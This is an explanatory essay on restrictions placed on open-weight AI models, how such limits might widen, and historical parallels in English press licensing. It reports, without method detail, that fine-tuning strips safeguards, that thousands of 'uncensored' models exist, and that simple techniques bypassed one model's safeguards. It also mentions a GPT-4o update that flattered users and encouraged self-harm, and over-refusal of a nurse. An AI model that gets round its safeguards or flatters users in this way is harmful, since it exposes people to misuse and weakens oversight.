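# Content restrictions on open-weight AI models and who defines harm

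## Open weights, the limits placed on them, and the dispute over widening

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own hardware and alter it. Meta, OpenAI and Amazon in the United States have released models this way, as have DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in China. The most capable commercial systems, such as Anthropic's Claude, are closed, so customers send requests to the company's servers and never hold the weights.

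Developers, the websites that host models, and governments place limits on open-weight models in the name of safety. Some are content restrictions, which govern what a model knows, what it will produce and what people may use it for. Others are release restrictions, which govern whether, when or to whom a developer may publish the weights. People who work on these models disagree about whether such limits tend to widen once they exist, and about who should decide what counts as harm.

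### What publishing the weights changes

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with advisers from over 30 countries, places AI models on a scale of openness. The scale starts with models that nobody outside the company can access, followed by chat apps, paid access for programmers, and weights that anyone can download. At the far end, the developer releases weights, training data and code together, with no restrictions on use. Only that last arrangement matches what programmers usually mean by "open source", and few releases meet that standard. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

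For questions of control, the weights matter more than the missing data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, explains that whoever holds the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning costs very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to build a leading model from scratch. Much of the value of open release comes from fine-tuning, since a small team can adapt a model to a minority language, or to medical note-taking while keeping patients' data on its own machines. But fine-tuning also lets users undo the developer's safeguards, sometimes by accident. The paper cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

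Publication is also permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way after publishing its weights that August. People now download that model more than 3 million times a month, and every copy runs whether or not OpenAI still approves. A hosting site can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who kept the file can post it elsewhere.

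A closed developer can also monitor for misuse, ban customers and fix a fault for all users at once. These tools depend on control over access, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats them as permanently lost once the weights are released.

### Five stages at which a limit can apply

Limits can be added to a model at any stage, from the collection of training text to the use of the finished model. How much of a limit remains after the model is downloaded depends largely on the stage at which it was added.

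The earliest way developers can limit a model is data filtering, which means removing chosen material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Every copy of the model then has the same gap in its knowledge, which makes filtering harder to undo than safeguards added later, though someone who has the missing material can still train it back in. Outsiders also find this stage the hardest to inspect. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often do not disclose how much data they filtered, so users may be unable to learn which subjects a company judged too dangerous to include.

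Developers also control refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, but users can remove trained-in refusals from models they have downloaded. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, reported in a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that a search of Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, returned about 7,000 models that people had explicitly altered to lack safeguards and had labelled "uncensored" or something similar. The count doesn't show how many people use these models or for what, and the original developers cannot see that either. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model, and security specialists who see legitimate uses for such models in cybersecurity research and in simulating attacks. After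 download, refusal training restrains only people who lack the skill or the wish to remove it, though that may well be most people.

A licence, by contrast, binds the user without altering the model. The developer writes a use policy listing forbidden uses, which users must accept to download the model. The policy remains legally binding after the download, but enforcement is less certain. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's Llama models although the licence expressly forbade it. Standard software licences such as MIT and Apache mostly deal with copyright and redistribution, so a developer who picks one of those has not set a use policy.

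Hosting sites make their own rules. On Hugging Face, any user can report a model, which opens a public discussion, according to the company's *Moderation* page. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists the criteria as the model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it, which leaves a good deal to judgement. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models that imitate real people, which users had employed to make pornography of those people without their consent. Users then organised to archive the banned models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported. The payment processors, which neither build nor host models, had in effect settled a question about harm, but only on Civitai.

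Law can intervene at every other stage. A government can order a developer to filter data, order a host to delete files, forbid publication, or punish a user. The law still applies to people after they download a model (fraud committed with a model on a home computer is still fraud), but it is hard to enforce against copies that are abroad or that nobody knows about. Where no law applies, the developer decides alone. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, describes this process for gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. OpenAI postponed the release, trained versions of the model for malicious tasks, concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models already available, and published it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting any comparable tests.

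Refusal training and a licence are the easiest limits for a developer to add, but also the easiest for a determined user to bypass. Anyone who wants limits that are harder to bypass has to turn to the training data or to hosts and governments, and either choice extends the restriction to a new stage.

### What counts as widening

A restriction widens when it covers more subjects, applies at a lower level of capability, binds more people, operates at more stages, or carries a heavier penalty. It narrows when the reverse happens. For example, a hypothetical rule might fine a company that trains large models for publishing one that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. That rule could widen in each of these five ways.

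| Measure | The invented rule at first | The same rule after widening |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects covered | Nerve agents | Nerve agents and computer hacking |
| Capability threshold | Models that can guide a novice through every step | Models that give a trained chemist any help |
| People bound | Companies that train large models | Those companies and any hobbyist who fine-tunes a model |
| Stage at which it applies | Publication of the weights | Publication and the choice of training data |
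| Penalty | A fine | A prison sentence |

Each measure needs its own score because a rule can widen on one and narrow on another. If a government added hacking to the list but exempted universities, the rule would cover more subjects and fewer people, and a single total would not show either change.

Two other cases could mislead someone counting changes. A developer may split one heading in its list of harms, such as "violence", into six more detailed ones, making the list longer even though it may cover nothing new. A fixed threshold will also apply to more models every year because models improve, so the rule will affect more developers without having changed.

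Whether a wider restriction is justified depends largely on whether the danger behind it has grown. The usual measure is marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools and sources. An extension is reasonable if it deals with a subject where marginal risk has risen, but it goes beyond that justification if it covers subjects, people or weaker models for which nobody has shown such a rise.

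Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk is difficult to estimate and that small increases can compound, so the total may climb substantially even when each new release looks acceptable next to the last one. A regulator who compares each model only with its predecessor could therefore approve a long series of small increases that add up to a very dangerous level of risk, while one who looks at the running total could block a model that adds almost nothing. As a result, two people can accept the same evidence about a model and still disagree about whether a new restriction on it is an overreach.

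### Growing capability and the gap between open and closed models

Hacking is the clearest current case of a danger that has grown. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model from Zhipu had strong abilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

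The paper comes from Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Zhipu, but other evidence supports its capability finding. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, against 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, though they caution that some scores are based on only a few tests. A rule-maker who added hacking to a list of restricted subjects in 2026 could cite a real change in capability, but this evidence would not support adding an unrelated subject such as crude humour.

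How quickly dangers of this sort reach the public depends on how far open models trail closed ones. To measure this lag, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a broad index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Using its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026 to that spring, slightly more than it had measured in October 2025. These findings suggest a lag of roughly three to four months in general ability.

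In cybersecurity the lag looks somewhat longer. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated break-in to a company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from fewer exercises. When a run stalls, it is also unclear whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Epoch's October figure for cybersecurity was six to seven months.

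A follow-up, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the lag between openly available models and the frontier had broadly held while the open models' cyber ability had risen. The lag is the time defenders have to prepare before a capability arrives in a form without dependable safeguards. For a rule tied to danger, the level of ability matters more than the lag, though people tend to quote the lag, because a steady lag behind a fast-moving frontier still means that more dangerous models keep arriving.

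### Three views of where the limits lead

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that open weights are the only way for users to own their AI, since companies let people use closed systems only under company guidelines. If AI becomes central to life, that could be the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". But open weights also remove gatekeeping, so nobody can stop a criminal from using a downloaded model for hacking, harassment or child sexual abuse imagery. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, but made a statement supporting open models without dangerous capabilities, a condition Alexander thinks open models will soon fail to meet.

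Alexander expects restriction to come suddenly, because governments dislike preparing for disasters and overreact after them. In this forecast, criminals will do some billions of dollars of damage with open models and "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". Expecting a ban anyway, Alexander advises safety advocates not to spend effort on one now, and allows that the defenders of open weights may turn out to be right. Alexander concedes that the argument is weak on biological terrorism, because attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the first attack might not be small. The forecast is compatible with either kind of widening, since a ban after a real disaster would respond to a danger but could easily go further than the danger required.

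Others expect limits to spread and to concentrate power even without a disaster. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for harm, so a rule requiring safe models can only be met by denying people direct access to them. He argues that those inside the few companies with full access would then hold a large and growing advantage over everyone else, and that a board licensing model developers could become the most powerful group in the world. Howard would regulate risky uses rather than development. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (June 2026), Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu call recent measures, including a new executive order on reviewing AI models, a possible "opening salvo". They fear that later rules will restrict or ban open models, perhaps unintentionally, and benefit what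 they call the duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing safeguards, complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable.

A single narrow release rule would concentrate power, though, if only large companies could afford to comply with it. Evidence that limits favour incumbents is therefore not by itself evidence that the limits widen.

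A second group believes that limits can be set for severe dangers and kept from widening to lesser ones. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, in which the most capable models face the strictest conditions and developers publish weights after showing that the risks are manageable. Petropoulos and colleagues add that the weights of some future models might go only to verified users, for approved purposes. They argue that this would protect openness, because one serious misuse could end it. Casper and colleagues address technical safeguards rather than governance. They accept that enough fine-tuning can defeat any safeguard, and aim to make harmful modification sufficiently laborious. They focus largely on dangerous capabilities such as biological weapons knowledge.

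The tiered proposal is weak on the disputed question of whether restrictions will widen. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish, and Petropoulos and colleagues say the framework will need continuing adjustment as capabilities and misuse change. Those adjustments could widen or narrow the restrictions. Whether the tiers stay limited to severe dangers would depend on who makes the adjustments and what evidence they must produce, and the proposal leaves most of that for later.

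The remaining view is that limits on published weights mostly fail or lapse. The strongest evidence for it includes the 7,000 altered models, the Civitai archive, and the observation by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, in September 2026 that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The limited reach of national law also supports this view. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that an American ban would leave Chinese models spreading through other countries, available to anyone who wished to misuse them. Hedlin himself proposes public funding for safer American open models, which puts him closer to those who want targeted safeguards.

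A limit that fails may still stay in place, however. Howard calls the attempt to control copies "pointless and ineffective", and he sees this as a reason for concern. He thinks a government that was serious about control would have to go on to monitor personal computers, because models are so easy to copy and people could pool ordinary gaming hardware to train new ones. If he is right, limits that don't work are the most likely to widen, unless the people enforcing them give up first.

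## Theory: why a restriction might widen or narrow

Howard fears that a government unable to stop people copying weights would go on to monitor their computers. This is a slippery-slope argument, an objection to one measure because of another that might follow. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which you may like, materially raises the chance that other people will make decision B, which you oppose. Volokh later wrote in *Slippery Slope June* that slippery slopes are more complicated than people assume when they treat the phrase as enough to settle a dispute or reject it as a fallacy, because slippage can happen, and people can resist it, in several ways.

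### When a slippery-slope argument holds

The fallacious version of the argument holds that a ban on models that help a chemist a great deal must eventually cover models that help only slightly, because no exact point separates the two. But a limit can stay where it is set even when it divides a continuous scale, as speed limits do.

A clear boundary can also move. In *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* (2003), Volokh discusses a standard objection that people who can distinguish A from B today could also do so tomorrow. He replies that a different "we" will be deciding. A legislator who votes for a rule about nerve agents has no control over what later legislators do with it.

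A sound argument therefore has to estimate how much A raises the probability of B. Someone who opposes B should still support A if the benefit of A is greater than the harm of B multiplied by that increase. Suppose a nerve-agent rule would do 10 units of good and a general ban on open weights would do 100 units of harm. If the rule raises the chance of the ban from 20% to 25%, it adds 5 units of expected harm and is worth having, but if it raises the chance to 40%, it adds 20 units and isn't. A critic who shows that a ban is 40% likely has given a reason to oppose the rule only if the ban would be less likely without it.

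A long chain of predictions is less likely to come true than it sounds. Four steps that are each 70% likely, given the step before, have only a 24% chance of all happening. A narrow restriction can also make a broader one less likely. Volokh accepts that blocking a modest measure may enrage a public that wants something done. If Alexander is right that a disaster would bring a panic ban, a narrow rule that prevented the disaster would make the ban less likely.

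*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on the logic of slippery slopes, argues that because people in law and policy usually have to justify what they do, a slope can depend on the reasons given for an action as well as on the action itself. This suggests asking whether the reason given for one restriction would also justify a further one. For example, the claim that a model can help a novice make a nerve agent does not justify banning crude humour, but the broader claim that the model can cause harm might.

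### How a first step leads to a second

Volokh begins with a world in which slippery slopes are unlikely. Voters there are well informed, keep their opinions, and like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Moderates can vote with the radicals to pass a first step, A, and then with the traditionalists to block a further step, B. His mechanisms are ways in which real politics differs from this world.

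A first step can lower the cost of the next. In an example Volokh invented, a city votes on street cameras. 20% of voters oppose all cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it, but 30% of each pro-camera group think any system costs too much. Cameras with face recognition get 42% and fail, while plain cameras get 56% and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection to cost disappears and face recognition passes with 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

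A first restriction can lead to a broader one in this way only if voters had opposed the broader one because of its cost, and if whatever the first one paid for can be reused. A test of whether a model knows about nerve agents would be little help in restricting political satire. But a register of everyone who publishes model weights would help a government enforce almost any later rule, much as a gun register, Volokh's main example, would help it confiscate guns.

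A weakly enforced rule can also make people want a stricter one, which is the mechanism behind Howard's fear. Volokh illustrates this with marijuana, assuming that a proposal needs 55% support to pass. The table keeps his percentages but replaces his marijuana example with a ban on publishing weights.

| Share of voters | Attitude | From no ban to a weak ban | From a weak ban to a strict one | Straight from no ban to a strict one |
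|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | As little restriction as possible | No | No | No |
| 20% | A ban is bad, but a flouted law is worse | No | Yes | No |
| 20% | A weak ban is best and a strict one worst | Yes | No | No |
| 10% | A weak ban is best and no ban worst | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10% | A strict ban is best and a flouted law worst | No | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | As much restriction as possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
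| Total in favour | | 60% | 60% | 50% |

A strict ban would fail if proposed at the start. The weak ban passes, people ignore it, and the 20% who dislike an ignored law more than a bad one switch to supporting the strict ban. Repeal then fails because only 50% prefer no ban to a strict one. This slide from a weak ban to a strict one requires a law that people can easily evade, and the thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face suggest that limits on weights are easy to evade. It also requires a sizeable group that dislikes the ban only mildly. Volokh's percentages don't establish whether that group exists for AI, though a poll could.

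Laws also affect what people believe. Someone who knows only that peyote is illegal may reasonably infer that it is dangerous, since Congress presumably consulted experts. Volokh expects this effect to be stronger when the subject is complicated, people have no firm opinion, and they trust the lawmakers. Many voters probably find AI complicated and have never thought about model weights, so a law against publishing some models could persuade them that publishing models is dangerous in general. The law would persuade fewer of them if they suspected that a large AI company had lobbied for it.

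How far a restriction spreads then depends largely on which reason for it people remember. They might take a nerve-agent rule to mean that nobody may publish instructions for mass killing, or that the government decides which models are safe to publish. The second reading would support far more bans. A first restriction also changes what looks moderate. In an experiment that Volokh describes, people split evenly over whether a cheap or a mid-priced camera was the better deal. When an expensive camera was added, they favored the mid-priced one over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, if the largest models were already banned and a ban on all models was under discussion, a ban on medium-sized ones could look like a compromise.

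Restrictions can shrink the group that would resist the next one. In another of Volokh's examples, half of all voters own guns. If 80% of owners oppose a handgun ban and 75% of non-owners support it, the ban gets 47.5% of the vote and fails. A costly training requirement then discourages new buyers until owners make up only 40% of voters. The ban now gets 53%, though neither group's opinion has changed. A licence that led hobbyists to give up fine-tuning would work the same way, but people who run their own models are a small part of any electorate, so the companies that build products on open weights probably matter more. The opposite can also happen, since every company that adopts a free model gains a reason to lobby against restricting it.

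Exemptions create pressure for equal treatment. Some voters would accept school vouchers for all private schools or for none, but object to vouchers that exclude religious schools, so a scheme limited to secular schools may expand to include religious ones. Companies could raise the same objection to a release rule that exempted universities. This pressure arises only if people see the two cases as alike and mind the unequal treatment more than the rule itself. They could then restore equality by applying the rule to universities or by exempting companies. In American free-speech law, the pressure seems to have favored fewer restrictions. In 1948 the Supreme Court extended the protection given to political advocacy to entertainment as well, partly because the two were hard to tell apart.

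A series of small steps may pass because no single step seems worth opposing. Volokh observes that journalists rarely cover the sixth or seventh step in a sequence, and that busy voters defer to institutions they trust. Small steps work when supporters care a great deal and opponents hardly care. A hosting site could easily expand its restrictions this way by adding one forbidden use to its policy every year. It would be harder for a government to lower a computing threshold this way, because AI companies have staff who monitor such announcements.

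All these percentages are hypothetical. They show that one law can lead to a further one even when no voter changes their mind, though with other percentages it wouldn't. Volokh writes that his analysis "cries out for empirical research" and gives no estimate of how often first steps lead further.

### Judgements that broaden as examples grow rare

Volokh's voters mostly have a steady idea of what they are voting on, but psychologists have found that people's idea of what they are judging can change. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, ran seven experiments with Harvard students. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For about half the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 trials.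 These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The others, who saw a steady mix, didn't change their judgments.

The effect was hard to remove. It appeared among 39 students even though the researchers had told them what to expect, and among 37 students whether blue dots became rare suddenly or gradually. In a version with 91 students, some were told to answer consistently, and some of those could also win $10 for doing so. Compared with students who got no instruction, those offered money shifted less and those only told to be consistent shifted more. In a version with 22 students, blue dots became more common, and the students' idea of blue narrowed.

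Two further experiments used less simple concepts. As threatening faces became rare, 48 students judging 800 computer-generated faces came to see more of the neutral ones as threats. Another 84 students played ethics reviewers and judged 240 proposals for experiments. After unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. (One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would really cause itching.)

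In all of these experiments, the shift was in borderline cases. The coefficient for the shift in the researchers' statistical model was 12.5 in the first dot experiment (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 16.1) and 5.1 for the proposals (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). These intervals make chance an unlikely explanation, but the coefficients don't translate directly into a number of extra rejections.

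Levari and colleagues relate their result to "concept creep", a term from the psychologist Nick Haslam. He argued in 2016 that psychology's concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice had spread outward to new kinds of behaviour and downward to milder cases. In a restriction on AI, outward creep would add restricted subjects and downward creep would lower the threshold for restricting content. But Haslam's examples are all concepts that grew, so they can't show how often concepts stay the same or shrink. Growth also isn't always an error, since a broader definition of abuse may include real harm that the old one missed. Some people see these changes as political correctness and others as a social awakening, and Levari and colleagues don't take a side.

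The laboratory finding reversed when people were told whether each answer was right, according to *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). Without feedback, the 51 people analysed in an online experiment broadened their idea of blue as blue dots became rare, as in 2018, but they narrowed it when given feedback. In a pilot study, the narrowing was also larger than the broadening (1.2 standard deviations against 0.6). An experiment with 48 people and a range of bumpy and rounded shapes gave similar results, except that people who had the feedback round first did not broaden their idea of the category afterwards.

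The effect may also not be universal. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite studies that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's, and later work by Levari in which a wider range of examples reduced or removed it. They also trained a small neural network on a comparable task. It favoured the category that had become common and missed 39% of the rare items, the opposite of the human pattern. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page nominates the 2018 paper for replication and asks for collaborators.

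These students had no written definition of blue, no colleagues to consult and no appeals. A company's safety team can write its definition down and rejudge the same old cases every year to see whether its answers have changed. Feedback is probably the most important difference, and institutions get it unevenly. A hosting site hears from people whose models it wrongly removed. A developer who trains a model to refuse certain requests seldom learns that a refused question was harmless, and sees nothing once people have downloaded the weights.

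The experiments also predict broadening only where examples are becoming rare. That might be the case for a moderator who has already removed the worst models from a site, but it isn't for hacking in 2026. Capable models are becoming more common there, so the dot experiments would predict narrower judgements, if they apply at all. Daniel Gilbert, one of the researchers, said in a Harvard news release carried by Medical Xpress (2018) that institutions may need mechanisms to guard against the effect, because knowing about it is not enough, and that nobody yet knew what would work. Given Lyu and colleagues' result, regular feedback on mistakes is a good candidate.

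### Do better safety methods help censors?

Restrictions might also widen because the tools for imposing them improve. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods, the techniques developers use to make a model behave as they intend, work equally well for any purpose. A developer who can train a model to withhold bomb-making instructions can also train it to withhold the history of a massacre. Ball and Hackemann report that Chinese regulators require developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, changes to the hidden instructions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, appear to have moved its answers towards Musk's views.

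Data filtering is the most lasting of these methods, but it also takes the most resources, since it requires vast computing power and access to the whole training process. Refusal training takes fewer resources. Hidden instructions and filters that block answers as the model runs take the fewest, and an operator can change them in minutes. But they aren't included with open weights unless the user chooses to install them, which leaves a censor of downloaded models with data filtering and refusal training.

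Ball and Hackemann also claim that a more precise filter makes censorship more effective. Greater precision can narrow an existing ban, but it can also make officials more willing to add new ones. Suppose a filter for one forbidden subject checks a million harmless questions a day and wrongly blocks 1% of them, or 10,000. A better version wrongly blocks 0.1%, or 1,000. Officials who had rejected a second ban because it would block another 10,000 harmless questions can now impose it and block only 1,000. If they add nine subjects, each with 1,000 wrongly blocked questions, and the errors don't overlap, the filters again block 10,000 harmless questions a day, but ten subjects are forbidden instead of one.

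Whether a more precise filter widens or narrows a restriction depends on what was holding officials back. If they were worried about blocking innocent users, precision removes that obstacle and makes new bans easier. If they didn't want to ban anything else, or the law prevented it, precision only spares innocent users. A censor who never cared about innocent users gains least, since a crude filter was already good enough. A new ban also takes work, because a filter that recognises questions about nerve agents won't recognise criticism of a president until someone has collected examples of it.

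Ball and Hackemann's cases show that governments and owners already use these methods for political ends, but not that better methods caused the bans. China controlled newspapers and search engines before it had chatbots, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can simply block foreign models. Their evidence fits Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism, in which the wish to restrict comes first and a better tool makes it easier to act on. They call for more transparency, tests for suppressed information and competition between models, but not for an end to alignment research, since badly aligned models can also injure people.

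### Thresholds that move and thresholds that stay put

A law can come to bind more developers without any vote or new tool. For example, a law might cover every model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations) when that much computing costs $100 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the cost after *t* years is $100 million × (1/2)^(*t*/2), or $25 million after four years and about $3 million after ten. A medium-sized company that could not afford to reach the threshold at first could then cross it. Legislators who meant to regulate a few very large companies may end up regulating those companies' suppliers and customers too.

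Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the number needed also halves every two years, then after four years a model as capable as the ones the law first covered needs only 2.5 × 10^25 operations and costs about $6 million to train, and the law does not cover it. A fixed threshold can thus cover more and more developers while missing models as capable as those it used to cover. Someone is then likely to propose a lower threshold to cover those models again.

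Legislators could instead tie the threshold to the best available models, for example by covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used for the largest one. When the largest model grows from 10^27 operations to 10^28, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 10^27. The law continues to bind a small group of leading developers, while everyone else regains the freedom to publish models that fall below the new threshold.

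But a model that the law covers one year may fall outside it the next, even though it is just as dangerous. That is reasonable for abilities that defenders can catch up with, for example by using newer models to find and fix the flaws that older ones exploit. It makes little sense for nerve agents, which don't become less deadly because a better model exists. A threshold based on tests of dangerous ability would avoid both problems, but it would give a good deal of power to whoever writes the tests.

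### What holds a restriction back

According to Volokh, people tend to extend a policy when its benefits are easier to see than its drawbacks, and to underrate it when the drawbacks are easier to see. The drawbacks of excessive refusals are easy to see. When a model refuses to answer a nurse's question about overdoses, the nurse knows at once and may complain. But when a company decides not to publish a model, nobody can name the research that would have depended on it. Visible drawbacks should therefore restrain content restrictions more than release restrictions.

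When less restricted models are available, annoyed users can switch to them, which is one reason Ball and Hackemann want many developers to survive. But they also say that a developer that wants to sell in a large, strict market may apply that market's rules everywhere to save the expense of separate versions. Unrestricted rivals discourage companies from refusing too much, but they can also provoke governments, because the enforcement slide in the table starts with a rule that people easily escape.

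Organised users can stop small steps from passing unnoticed. Volokh defends groups such as the National Rifle Association and the American Civil Liberties Union for this reason, arguing that opposing a modest measure can be rational for someone who fears the next one. But their opposition may also defeat a good measure. Many supporters of open weights might accept a rule about nerve agents if they were sure it would stop there. Volokh's suggested remedies include a firm legal right that blocks the later step and a package in which each side wins something, so that neither gains momentum. A nerve-agent rule could come with an explicit right to publish any model that passes the test. Volokh also wants courts to tolerate unequal treatment in most laws, so that they aren't obliged to extend a limited measure.

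An expiry date changes what happens when no side has enough votes. In the table, the strict ban survives because repeal needs 55% and gets 50%. If the ban expired after five years, its supporters would need 55% to renew it, and they also have only 50%, so the ban would end. Renewal can become a routine that few people notice, in which case the expiry date makes little difference. Legislators could also pass the weak ban again and repeat the slide. But the 20% who wanted a weak ban and got a strict one might refuse the second time, and without them the weak ban gets only 40%.

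## Historical cases: press licensing, obscenity law and internet filtering

England's Licensing Act of 1662 was due to expire after two years, but Parliament kept renewing it, and it governed printing for 27 of the next 33 years. The House of Commons let the Act lapse in 1695, ending a system that had begun in 1530 with a ban on fifteen books.

The records of press licensing, obscenity law and British internet filtering are long enough to score each case on the five measures of widening. For books and websites, the amount of harm needed for the rule to apply replaces the capability threshold. All three cases are famous partly because the restrictions grew, so they are better evidence of how restrictions widen than of how often they do.

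### Press licensing in England, 1530 to 1695

The fifteen works Henry VIII banned were by religious reformers such as William Tyndale, who had translated the New Testament into English. Within weeks, a second proclamation added more titles and forbade anyone to print scripture in English until a bishop had examined it (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538*). In November 1538 the king extended the requirement to every book in English, with his Privy Council examining most of them. The Council had too much other work to do this well, and printers and importers went on supplying illegal books.

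In 1585–86, under Elizabeth I, printers entered only 30 works in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, compared with a yearly average of 147 between 1576 and 1640. According to Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*, the Archbishop of Canterbury wanted stricter rules to control licensing, and the Company's leading members wanted them to protect their monopolies. No more than ten of these members held the rights to the most profitable books, and poorer printers had begun copying those books. The monopolists warned the Privy Council that if anyone could print, heresy and treason would spread. Seven weeks later Star Chamber, a royal court, ordered every press owner to register, confined new presses to London, Oxford and Cambridge, and allowed the Company to smash presses used for illegal printing. The decree also made breaking the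 Company's own trade rules an offence that Star Chamber could punish.

The decree of 1637 went further. According to Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637*, it covered books contrary to "good life, or good manners" as well as those that attacked the Church or the government. Senior judges licensed law books, ministers licensed history, and the Archbishop and the Bishop of London licensed philosophy and poetry. Printers needed a new licence even for a reprint. Anyone who made a press had to notify the Company, and anyone who set one up without permission faced the pillory and a whipping through London.

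Four years later Parliament abolished Star Chamber as part of its struggle with Charles I, and the licensing system collapsed with it. Deazley's *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* describes how the Company, by then losing money to pirates, offered to help Parliament suppress harmful books. Parliament was having trouble controlling hostile pamphlets, and in June 1643 it restored licensing under its own authority and appointed its own censors. Mendle, a historian at the University of Alabama, notes that critics could hardly tell the new ordinance from the 1637 decree.

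One of those critics, the poet John Milton, asked Parliament to reconsider the ordinance in *Areopagitica* (1644). Part of his case was a slippery-slope argument that if the purpose of licensing was to improve people's manners, then "we must regulat all recreations and pastimes", including songs and dancing. The argument doesn't apply to a ban whose only purpose is to stop treason. Milton did not oppose all censorship. Dobranski points out in *Principle and Politics* that Milton objected to requiring approval before printing. Parliament kept the system and passed further controls in 1647 and 1649.

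After the monarchy returned, the 1662 Act copied much of the 1637 decree but softened its penalties and dropped the licensing of reprints. Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* records renewals in 1664 and 1665, a lapse in 1679 and a revival in 1685. Charles II still restricted the press during the lapse, using a proclamation in 1680 to suppress unlicensed newsbooks.

In February 1695 the Commons refused to renew the Licensing Act, and the Lords tried to restore it. The Commons responded with eighteen reasons for letting it lapse, most about trade. The Stationers' Company charged scholars high prices for poor editions of classical authors. Imported books could rot at the customs house while the importer waited for an inspector. A smith who made ironwork for a press without telling the Company faced a £5 fine, even if he did not know what it was for. Only a few reasons concerned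 censorship itself. One was that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining the word, so its meaning would have been different if the Catholic James II had kept his throne. Another was that the Act had failed to stop seditious books, and the ordinary courts could already punish the people who wrote them.

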